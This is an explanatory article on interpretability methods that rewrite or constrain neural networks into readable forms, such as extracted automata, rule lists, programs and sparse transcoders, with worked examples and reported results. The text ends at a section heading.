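# Rewriting Trained Neural Networks and Building In Causal Structure to Make Them Explainable

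## What it means to explain a network by changing it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large table of numbers, which a training procedure sets by making repeated small corrections on data. No person writes these numbers or can read them as reasons for the network's behaviour. Interpretability research tries to work out what such networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Most of its methods study a trained network without changing it, but a smaller family changes the network to explain it. Some of these methods rewrite the network after training, replacing all or part of it with something a person can follow, such as rules, program code, a layer in which only a few units are active at once, or a short list of named concepts, while trying to preserve what the network does. Others constrain training so that particular internal parts represent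 variables a person chose in advance.

Rewriting a network to make it readable produces a different network, so anyone who wants to explain the original must show that what is true of the rewritten network is also true of the original.

### What training fixes and what it leaves open

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, then applies a simple step, such as turning negative results into zero. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the numbers passed between layers, called activations, change with each input.

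Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and then alternates between attention layers and feedforward layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each attention head computes a weight for every token so far, then adds the weighted mixture of those tokens' numbers to the current token's numbers. Feedforward layers process each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

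Training a language model lowers its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a lot of text. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and it can be read as the number of equally likely options among which the model is in effect choosing. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports a loss of 3.19 per token for the small open model Pythia 160M, which is a perplexity of about 24. Many rewriting experiments report the damage they do as a rise in loss, and a rise of 0.1 multiplies the perplexity by about 1.1.

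A trained network's weights determine its output for every input. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, observe that the network's computation is fully specified mathematically but still hard to understand. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, attribute this to the fact that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The loss depends only on the outputs, so any weights that make it low are acceptable, however they compute those outputs.

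### Leaving the network alone, or not

Saliency maps explain a network's output without changing the network. They score each part of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph, by its influence on the output. Integrated gradients, a standard way to compute these scores, adds up the output's sensitivity to each input value along a path from a blank input to the real one. It works for any network, whereas GradCAM, another such method, works only for the convolutional networks common in image recognition. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) groups both with methods that relate inputs to outputs and give only a limited account of the processing in between.

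To probe a network, researchers run many inputs through it, record the activations at one layer, and train a small classifier to predict some property from them, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A good score means that the property can be decoded from that layer, but not necessarily that the network uses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe cases where a linear probe is highly accurate but pushing the activations in the probe's direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour.

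A rewrite has an advantage over both, which is that it runs. Anyone can feed the same inputs to the rewrite and to the original and measure how far apart the outputs are. A loose verbal account of a network is hard to refute, while a replacement part that raises the loss has failed by a known amount. (Ablation, which removes a part or overwrites its output to see what changes, also alters the network, but as a passing experiment. Nobody keeps the damaged version.)

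Constraining how a network learns differs from rewriting a trained one, though the two overlap when researchers retrain a finished network. Zhang and colleagues, for example, choose starting weights that make a network exactly carry out a known algorithm for estimating statistics of an image's texture, then let training move the weights only a limited distance from that point. Without this limit, training can move the weights to values with no clear relation to the algorithm, even though the network's layout still matches it. A network built this way has no original to compare it with, so researchers have to check whether the intended meaning survives training and how much the constraint reduces accuracy.

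### Where the idea came from

Researchers have been turning trained networks into readable machines for about as long as such networks have existed. Around 1990, several groups trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a list of state values from step to step. The networks learned to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s according to a simple rule, such as rejecting any string with three 0s in a row. The groups then tried to recover the rule as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues divided each state neuron's range into a few equal intervals, which split the space of possible network states into boxes. They treated each box the network visited as one state of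 the automaton, recorded which box followed which on each symbol, and merged redundant states. Their networks, trained on 1,000 strings of a grammar unknown to the experimenters, usually misclassified under 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols. The extracted automaton matched the unknown grammar exactly and classified all of them correctly.

The extracted automaton captured the rule behind the data better than the network did, but it is a slightly false description of the network because it leaves out the network's mistakes. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, got several different automata from a single network, depending on how finely they divided the neurons' ranges, and more than one could fit all the training strings. Kolen, in *Fool's Gold*, objected that a network with continuous states need not contain a finite machine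 at all. However finely the ranges are divided, two states that start close together may diverge permanently, and the complexity of the extracted machine can depend on where the observer places the divisions. Kolen also granted that this matters little to an engineer who wants the automaton and will throw the network away. The technique has remained in use, and Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, recovered faithful automata for every language in a standard benchmark.

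Microscope AI is a proposal that applies the engineer's attitude with much larger stakes. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) presents it as Hubinger's interpretation of the views of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. People would train a model only to predict data, inspect it to find out what it had learned, and act on those findings themselves, instead of building AI systems that act in the world. Hubinger contrasts using Google Translate with having an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in it. The proposal depends on something like running a compiler backwards, from network to code that people can understand. Olah expected the code to be faithful but enormous, perhaps as large as the Linux kernel. Olah also thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with systems that act, and was mostly betting on other benefits of interpretability.

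Imitative generalisation, which Barnes described in 2021, searches directly over descriptions that people can read, whereas microscope AI trains a network and then looks for a readable version of it. It looks for the description *z* that maximises log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*), where the first term is how plausible a person finds *z* and the sum is how well a person given *z* predicts the training labels *y* from the inputs *x*. This takes far more judgements than people could make, so models trained to imitate human judgement are used instead. Suppose every husky in the training photographs stands on snow. "White in the lower half means husky" fits the labels as well as "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf", but people find it absurd, so the plausibility term rules it out. People then use the chosen description to label new photographs, and a model learns to copy them. The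 unsolved problem is what form *z* should take. A long text may be too clumsy to express what a network can learn, and if *z* is a network with labelled parts, we again need to know whether the labels are true.

Paulo and Belrose name both proposals as forerunners of their own work. They say the greatest ambition of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that studies internal computation, is to completely rewrite networks in a form that is easier for people to understand, while preserving their behaviour and performance.

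### Two senses of "causal"

Much of this work uses the language of cause and effect in two senses that are easy to confuse. Both rely on a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for each one that determines its value from the values of its direct causes, or parents. For example, the variables could be a switch, a lamp and the light in a room, each either 0 or 1.

- Lamp = Switch
- Light = Lamp

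The value of Switch comes from outside the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes an intervention on a variable as overriding that variable's rule while leaving all the others in place. If someone connects the lamp to a battery while the switch is off, "Lamp = 1" replaces the rule "Lamp = Switch". Light becomes 1, but Switch stays 0 because an intervention affects only variables downstream of it. If someone instead shines a torch into the room, Light is forced to 1 and the lamp stays off.

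Observing something and changing it support different conclusions. In Lagnado's (2024) example from *Causal Reasoning*, someone who sees the lights on in a house infers that a person is home, but someone who turns them on does not. Causes are usually defined in terms of such changes, or interventions. According to *Causal Learning* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, one variable causes another if and only if an intervention that changes the first will change the second.

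Suppose a network is trained on photographs of such rooms to output whether the switch is on. In the world, the switch, the lamp and the light cause the pixels. The network is also a causal system. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats activations and outputs as its variables and the layers' functions as its rules. The causes inside the network need not match the causes in the room. One unit might match the lamp perfectly in every photograph while no later layer uses it, because the output depends on overall brightness. Forcing that unit to 0 or 1 would not change the output. Another unit might control the output completely but correspond only to some blend of brightness and wallpaper, rather than to anything identifiable in the room.

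Joshi and colleagues bring both senses of "causal" into one framework. Causal representation learning studies causes in the world. It assumes that hidden variables produced the observations through an unknown process, and looks for conditions under which the data determine those variables, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. The claim that an attention head mediates a behaviour is instead about influence inside the model. *Mechanistic?* (2024) reserves the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" for work of this second kind, which excludes methods that only correlate activations with inputs or outputs. A method can therefore recover a hidden cause, such as the lamp in a set of photographs, without showing what drives a given network's output, and the reverse is also possible.

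### Three standards for a rewrite

A rewrite can be held to three standards, each harder to meet than the last. The weakest is that it gives the same outputs as the original on familiar data, meaning inputs like those used to build the rewrite. A harder standard is that it gives the same outputs on out-of-distribution data, meaning new data from a different source. Matching outputs on either kind of data is called behavioural fidelity. The hardest standard is mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the rewrite to compute its outputs in the same way as the original.

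Comparing a network with an automaton only on familiar data, such as short strings, can make them look more alike than they are. Omlin and Giles trained 25 recurrent networks on 1,000 strings each. On average, the networks erred on 0.84% of strings of up to 15 symbols and 4.59% of strings of 1,000 symbols. A correct automaton makes no errors at any length, so it would disagree with these networks more than five times as often on the long strings.

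Agreement on new data, even on all possible data, does not establish mechanistic faithfulness, as two sorting programs show. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already in order. Merge sort puts each half of the list in order, then combines the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Both return the same result for every list of numbers. Suppose we give both the list 4, 2, 3, 1 and stop them just before the last stage. Insertion sort holds 2, 3, 4 in order with the 1 still to place, while merge sort holds two ordered pairs, 2, 4 and 1, 3. If we overwrite the first number in each with a 9 and let them finish, insertion sort returns 1, 9, 3, 4 and merge sort returns 1, 3, 9, 4. Changing their internal state distinguishes the programs, which no test of outputs could do. Someone who used merge sort to explain a machine running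 insertion sort would therefore predict every output correctly but would be wrong about what happens if a part fails.

Trained networks differ in the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. A standard one-layer transformer learned the Clock algorithm, which represents each number as a point on a circle and adds the two angles. This requires multiplying the inputs together, which attention makes possible. A version with its attention held constant learned the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two points and finds which pair of opposite slices of the circle it falls in. Unlike Clock, Pizza has trouble when the two points are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet and are hard to tell apart.

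Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the second network and compared its output scores with formulas for the two algorithms. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance. The Clock formula, which is wrong for that network, still explained about 75%, so a decent fit to the outputs is weak evidence that an explanation of the network's internal workings is right.

Whether two networks perform the same computation depends on the level of description, which complicates every claim of mechanistic faithfulness. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined both Clock and Pizza networks and concluded that, despite their low-level differences, they carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. This is an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders under several divisors.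 Insertion sort and merge sort similarly differ in their steps, but both sort by comparison. To claim that a rewrite works the way the original does, one has to specify which internal variables should correspond, then intervene on them in both and check whether the two respond alike. Researchers call this relation causal abstraction.

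## Replacing the whole network with rules or code

The most thorough rewrite replaces the entire network with something a person can read from beginning to end, such as a list of if-then rules, a decision tree, a formula or a short program. The finite automata of the 1990s were rewrites of this kind. If *h* is the original network and *g* is the readable surrogate, most methods look for the *g* that minimises

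(average of *D*(*h*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) over inputs *x*) + λ · Ω(*g*)

*D* measures disagreement, for example 0 if the two give the same class and 1 if they do not. Ω measures complexity, such as the number of rules, and λ sets how much agreement to give up for simplicity. If λ is 0.001 and Ω counts rules, another rule is worth adding only if it removes more than one disagreement per thousand inputs. Penalties that count things, such as rules or variables, make the search hard. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that *p* input variables have 2ᵖ subsets and that finding the best linear model with a limited number of variables is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

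The average depends on which inputs go into it, so a surrogate can score well and still be wrong about rare inputs. A stricter goal is to find the shortest *g* such that *g*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) for every possible *x*.

### Querying the network or reading its weights

Some methods treat the network as a black box and train a readable model on its inputs and outputs. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) does this for a network that takes a hospital patient's discharge summary and gives a probability for each of 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes. For each code, the paper fits a linear model to predict the network's log probability from only the words in the summary, without using the correct codes.

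The linear models matched the network much better at ranking summaries than at making yes-or-no decisions. For a typical code, the linear model ranked a new summary to which the network assigned the code above one to which it did not about 98% of the time. With a fixed cut-off for yes or no, their agreement with the network had an F1 score (which balances missed codes against false alarms) of 0.42 out of 1. The linear models' outputs were not proper probabilities, which probably accounts for some of that gap.

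Querying works on any network, but the surrogate reflects only the inputs someone tried. Other methods use the weights to work out what each unit does, then combine the results layer by layer. These methods depend on the type of unit, and the computation they need grows quickly, but they can cover every input.

### NN2Rules, step by step

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) converts a network that gives yes-or-no answers into a list of rules that gives the same answer on every input. Each input feature must be a category, such as red or yellow, so numbers must be binned before training. The hidden units are ReLUs, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. NN2Rules divides the inputs into groups within which each unit's weighted sum stays on one side of zero, and stores each group as a rule with the formula that holds there.

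Suppose a unit has three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, each 0 or 1, and fires when 2*a* + *b* − *c* − 1.5 is above zero. The algorithm does not have to check all eight cases, because it fixes the inputs in order and, at each step, works out the highest and lowest sums that the remaining inputs allow.

- If *a* = 0, the highest possible sum is −0.5, so the unit is off whatever *b* and *c* are.
- If *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, the lowest possible sum is 0.5, so the unit is on whatever *c* is.
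- If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the sum is 0.5 − *c*, so the unit is on when *c* = 0 and off when *c* = 1.

The unit therefore fires exactly when *a* and (*b* or not *c*).

An output unit then takes the first unit's output, *u*, and a fourth input, *d*, and outputs yes when *u* + *d* − 1 is above zero. NN2Rules substitutes each group's formula for *u* into this sum. Where the first unit is off, *u* is 0 and the output is always no. Where *a* = *b* = 1, *u* is 1.5 − *c*, so the sum is 0.5 − *c* + *d* and the output is yes unless *c* = 1 and *d* = 0. In the last group, *a* = 1 and *b* = *c* = 0, so *u* is 0.5 and the output is yes only if *d* = 1.

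The rules match the network on every input because every part of the procedure is exact. The groups cover all inputs, and within each group the formula equals the unit's output, so substituting it into the next layer gives another exact formula. The final sigmoid, which maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1, exceeds 0.5 exactly when the sum exceeds zero. This match isn't guaranteed for networks with hidden sigmoid units, because the method has to approximate those units with a step function.

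This approach can require too many groups. With *n* binary inputs there are 2ⁿ cases, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and over a million for twenty. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, or about 10²³⁶. Grouping reduces the number of rules only if some inputs stop mattering once others are fixed. For a network that reports whether the number of 1s is odd, every input always matters, so twenty inputs would need 524,288 separate rules for "yes".

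Lal and Mithal tested networks with just nine hidden units, six in one layer and three in the next. They also tried a shortened rule list, with only the rules that matched at least one training example, and a decision tree trained on the network's answers.

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules for "yes", full list | Rules, shortened list | Agreement with network, shortened list | Agreement with network, decision tree |
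|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.6% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Car acceptability | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 95.1% |

The full list agrees with the network 100% of the time, but 12,802 rules are too many for anyone to read just to understand nine units. The shorter surrogates match the network well on average but much less often on its errors, which matter for debugging. Among the cars that the network misclassified, the decision tree gave the network's answer only 38.5% of the time and the shortened list 53.8%.

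### From small networks to programs

A program can use loops, so it describes a network that processes sequences of any length more naturally than a list of rules does. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, which automatically turns small recurrent networks into Python code.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly. The numbers in that network's hidden state usually look meaningless, partly because many different sets of weights give identical behaviour. MIPS picks a simpler equivalent set, in which the state values interact with each other as little as possible, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

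The states that a network visits often fall into tight clusters, which MIPS then tries to label with bits or whole numbers. Suppose a state value is only ever 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2, and the program can store 1, 2, 4 and 5 instead. Once the states have labels, a lookup table describes the whole network. Finally, MIPS uses symbolic regression, which searches combinations of simple operations for the shortest formula that reproduces the table.

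For a network trained to add binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, which represented two bits, the output digit and the carry. The resulting program performs ordinary column addition. It outputs 1 if an odd number of the carry and the two input digits are 1, and carries 1 if at least two of them are. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which no amount of testing could show. The proof applies to the network only where it behaves the same way as the program.

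In early 2024, MIPS solved 32 of 62 benchmark tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo, given examples and asked to write a program, solved 30. The comparison is dated, and it was not quite the right test of an explanation, because a language model can write a program that solves a task correctly but is unrelated to how a particular network solves it. MIPS sometimes failed because noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no simple formula fitted it. It also failed on tasks such as finding the most common number so far, where the network kept track of continuous quantities and had no discrete states to find.

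Two systems from 2026 extend this work to transformers. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer that is easy to convert into code. Each attention head learns to copy one number from one earlier position, and each small feedforward unit takes only two numbers, so symbolic regression can find a formula for it. The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, against 21 for MIPS, and they also handled five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS cannot. On one of the 24, a task about motion in a magnetic field, accuracy was 2%. The main limitation is that the network has to be built this way from the start, so the method cannot convert an ordinary transformer that is already trained.

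*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary small transformers and translates their weights into RASP, a programming language whose operations mimic attention and feedforward layers. The resulting program gives the same outputs as the network, provided the network's normalisation steps can be treated as linear. The program has a variable for each path that information can take through the layers, so its length grows exponentially with depth. The researchers then delete as much of the program as they can while it still makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

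The translation of a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string ran to 16,201,616 lines, and pruning cut it to three. The short program counts how often each character has appeared and gives the highest score to the most common one. The method worked on all eight algorithmic tasks where the network also handled strings longer than those in training, and on none of the three where it did not. For formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by strict rules, it worked on 9 of the 14 where the networks generalised to longer strings. Huang and colleagues take the failures on networks that do not generalise as a sign that these networks contain no short program. That is plausible, but extraction also failed on the other five formal languages, where the networks did generalise.

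### A good fit can still be the wrong formula

Symbolic regression can also be the last step of a rewrite that aims at scientific understanding. In *A train—prune—readout—rewrite workflow for interpretable quantum learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compute properties of quantum states. These networks have a learned curve on every connection, and the nodes only add their inputs. The pruned network has an exact formula, but it is a long nest of sums. Symbolic regression then searches for a short formula that approximates it.

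They tried this on two quantities with known formulas. One was purity, which measures how far a state is from being a random mixture. For a single quantum bit with outcome probabilities *x*₁ and *x*₄ and a third number *x*₂, purity is 1 − 2*x*₁*x*₄ + 2|*x*₂|². The rewrite gave 1.0003 − 1.9839*x*₁*x*₄ + 1.9246|*x*₂|², which is clearly the right formula. The other was entropy, whose formula involves logarithms. The search did not allow them, so it returned another quadratic formula, which still explained about 98% of the variance in the network's output. Someone who saw only that score and did not already know the answer would have had little reason to doubt the formula.

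The result also depended heavily on how the experimenters grouped the variables. When they combined variables in a way that ignored the physics, the fit to the network's output for purity fell from 0.9985 (where 1 is perfect) to 0.08. They reported no symbolic formulas for systems larger than one quantum bit.

### Rules for a large image classifier, and networks of logic gates

NeuroLogic extracts rules from a much larger network by rewriting only its end. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to ResNet50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. For each class, the method takes the 15 units in the second-to-last layer that contribute most to the class's score. It gives each unit the threshold that best separates images of that class from the rest, so that each unit becomes a statement that is true or false of an image. It then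 records which combinations of true and false occur for images of the class, an average of 236 per class. The rule for the class is that one of these combinations must hold.

Accuracy fell from 76.13% to 71.27%, so the rules differ from the network on at least 4.86% of images. The true figure is probably higher, since the rules may also get some images right that the network gets wrong. To interpret a unit, the researchers hide the part of the image that seems to activate it and check that the unit switches off. People then look at many such parts and name what they share. This produces rules such as "nose and ears and legs means English springer". But the nose-detecting unit still depends on all the earlier layers of ResNet50, which nobody has rewritten.

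Replacing the network all the way down to the pixels loses more accuracy. On handwritten digits, a network with four layers of 256 units scored 97.64% on new images, and its extracted rules scored 89.38%, with over 1,600 combinations per digit. When Geng and colleagues also replaced the units with simple pixel templates, accuracy was 83.44%. An older rule extractor crashed every time they tried it on the same network.

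In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) first chose a readable form for the surrogate, then trained it using the original network's outputs. Each unit in the surrogate applies one logical operation, such as AND or OR, to two inputs, and the last layer counts votes for each class. Training minimizes a weighted mixture of two losses, one for departing from the original network's probabilities and one for getting the true label wrong. One of these logic networks classified a patient as having hepatitis C by eight votes to seven, and a reader can trace each vote back to conditions such as "alkaline phosphatase above 40.62".

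The surrogates typically need a few thousand gate operations per prediction, while the originals need 7 to 94 million. Across 20 datasets, taking the best of four training variants for each, the surrogates were a median of about 3 percentage points less accurate than the originals, but on three datasets they were 19 to 27 points less accurate. On a heart disease dataset the surrogate scored 86.6% and the original 83.8%, so the two must disagree on some predictions. Suh and Jha report the surrogates' accuracy but not how often their predictions match the originals', so their results do not establish how well any of these logic networks would explain the original.

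### Why keep the original?

If a readable surrogate works well, it is not obvious why anyone should keep the original. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use readable models from the start for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that always agreed with the original would make the original unnecessary. If the two might disagree, she writes in a passage that Wood-Doughty and colleagues quote, we cannot know which to trust. Vidal and Ferry note that quite different models are almost equally accurate on many tasks, which supports her argument because choosing a readable one may sacrifice little accuracy.

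Wood-Doughty and colleagues reply that no surrogate fitted after training is perfectly faithful, but that we can measure how faithful it is and decide whether that is enough. Before using the surrogate to explain an important prediction, we can check that both models make it. This check is fairly weak because two models can reach the same answer for different reasons. They accept that a surrogate could replace the original where explainability matters more than accuracy. In their own case, the surrogate was substantially less accurate, with an F1 score of 0.33 on the true medical codes, compared with 0.54 for the network.

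I think Rudin's argument is most convincing for tables with a few dozen meaningful columns, and much less convincing for images or language, where readable models perform far worse than neural networks.

Even those who accept it may want to train the original network first. Linear models trained on the network's outputs ranked summaries far better than linear models trained directly on the true medical codes (a score of 0.90 against 0.60, where 0.5 is chance), although the models trained on the true codes were better at picking the eight most likely codes for a patient. If a network is already in use, replacing it does not help anyone find out what it has been doing.

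### What stops this from working on language models

These methods work when the network does one thing and either its inputs can be enumerated or its internal states are discrete. Language models meet none of these conditions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so an exact list of rules is impractical unless almost all of the input is almost always irrelevant. Reading the program from the weights is also impractical, because the exact program grows exponentially with depth and reached 16 million lines with only four layers.

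Pruning worked on that program because a three-line solution existed. A whole language model may have no short equivalent. Huang and colleagues think one is unlikely to be expressible as a simple RASP program because its training data are so varied, though it might contain short programs for particular tasks. Finding a discrete code is also harder because transformers often store more features than they have units by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Zhang, Bi and colleagues name superposition as the main obstacle to extracting formulas from ordinary transformers.

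Allowing the surrogate to disagree with the network sometimes makes it shorter, but researchers then have to choose the inputs on which to measure the disagreement, and a surrogate that does well on those may fail on text from elsewhere. Rewriting one part at a time is easier, because the rest of the network keeps running and researchers can immediately measure how much damage the new part does. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) reports replacing 30–40% of a language model's attention heads with short programs while preserving the model's ability to answer questions.

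## Replacing layers with sparse substitutes

Most work on rewriting language models part by part starts with the feedforward layers. A feedforward layer passes a token's list of numbers to thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the list, multiplies its own fixed pattern of numbers by the result, and adds the product to the list. Attention layers also add to this list, which researchers call the residual stream.

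Most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things, so people can't understand a layer by labeling each neuron with a single meaning.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores features in overlapping directions. For example, a network can store three features in two units by using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To find how active a feature is, a later layer can take the dot product of the units' values and the feature's direction, then set a negative result to zero.

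- If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the units hold 1 and 0. The totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, the correct strengths.
- If the second and third features are both active with strength 1, the units hold −1 and 0. The totals are −1, 0.5 and 0.5, so both features appear at half their real strength.

Superposition therefore works well when few features are active at once. This is usually true in language, because any one word is unrelated to most of what a model has learned. But the first unit's value changes with all three features, so no single label fits it.

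A wider layer can undo this. With three units in the example, each feature can have its own. But training could still spread every feature over several units, so researchers also limit how many can be active at once. This forces each active unit to account for as much as possible on its own.

### Transcoders

A transcoder is a wide substitute for one feedforward layer, with only a few units active for any token. Given the layer's input *x*, it computes

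*z* = TopK(W₁*x* + b₁)

output = W₂*z* + b₂

Each row of W₁, the encoder, is the pattern one unit responds to. TopK keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W₂, the decoder, is the pattern one unit adds to the output. If *k* is 2 and the scores are 3, 0.2, 1.5 and −1, the output is 3 times the first unit's pattern plus 1.5 times the third's, plus b₂. Training minimises the squared distance between this output and the real layer's output for the same *x*. Researchers call the units features, whether or not anyone knows what they respond to.

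In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used a version without TopK. It sets negative scores to zero and adds a penalty to the loss equal to a constant times the sum of the activations. The penalty pushes most activations to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that remain. TopK avoids this shrinkage and fixes the exact number of active features. A third option, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own learned threshold and sets any score below it to zero.

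A sparse autoencoder has the same encoder and decoder, but it tries to rebuild the same list of activations it takes in. It can describe what is present at one point in a network, but not how a layer turned its input into its output. Tracing a feature before the layer to a feature after it still means going through all the neurons in between, and the result holds only for one input.

Transcoders split this connection into two factors. An earlier feature's contribution to a later feature's score on the same token, leaving aside any route through attention, is

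(earlier feature's activation) × (its decoder pattern · the later feature's encoder pattern)

The second factor is the same for every input, so researchers can calculate it without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues did something similar for a feature in GPT-2, a small language model, by multiplying the feature's encoder pattern by the list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish surnames.

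They also tried to interpret 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's, a difference too small to mean much.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a larger gap with automated scoring. They also added a skip connection, which is an ordinary linear term:

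output = W₂ · TopK(W₁*x* + b₁) + W₃*x* + b₂

The skip term helps because, when the input changes slightly, a TopK transcoder with 32 active features can only move its output in 32 directions, while a feedforward layer can move its output in many more. The skip term supplies the missing linear part, and the features cover the rest.

To score each feature, a language model wrote a description of it from texts that activated it, then used the description to pick out the activating texts from a set in which only half activated the feature. The table shows these scores for three models, with 32 active features per token, and how much each model's loss rose with the substitute in place.

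| Model | Detection score, autoencoder | Detection score, skip transcoder | Rise in loss, autoencoder | Rise in loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

On Pythia 160M, the plain transcoder raised the loss by 1.23%, more than the autoencoder did, so the skip term accounts for the skip transcoder's better fit. However, the skip term is a dense weight matrix that nobody has interpreted, and Paulo and colleagues left its analysis for future work. Paulo and Belrose tried to have a language model simulate a skip transcoder's features from written descriptions.

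### Features that span several layers

Transcoders for separate layers often repeat each other, because the same concept tends to appear in layer after layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder instead. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that feedforward layer and every later one. If *a*(1) is the list of feature activations at layer 1, and W(1→3) is the decoder from layer 1 features to layer 3, the substitute output for layer 3 is

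W(1→3)*a*(1) + W(2→3)*a*(2) + W(3→3)*a*(3)

Training fits all the layers together. The loss is the squared error summed over layers, plus a penalty equal to a constant times the sum of tanh(*c* · *w* · *a*) over features, where *a* is a feature's activation, *w* is the overall size of its decoder patterns and *c* is another constant. Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the sum is close to a count of the active features.

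Cross-layer transcoders shorten the explanations. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, separate transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder needed only features at layer 1. But Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in the separate transcoders, and they note that if the original model does this too, the shorter explanation is wrong about how it works.

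Cross-layer transcoders also take a lot of compute. For a model with 36 layers, they need 702 encoder and decoder tables, compared with 72 for separate transcoders of the same width. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,844 hours to train on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

Even large transcoders fail to reproduce much of the original layers' output. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%.

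The errors also vary by layer. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. The transcoder with 10 active features in every layer left an average of 27.6% of the variance in the layers' outputs unexplained, but the figure was under 4% in the last layer and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Barez and colleagues had instead suggested that middle layers are often easier to reconstruct.

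Zhuo and colleagues then let the transcoder allocate the same total of 360 active features freely among the layers. It shifted many of them from the last layers to the middle ones, but this reduced the error in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 points and the average error to 27.1%. The fit is therefore worst in the middle layers, where Ameisen and colleagues found the more abstract features, and reallocating features does little to improve it.

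### Building a replacement model

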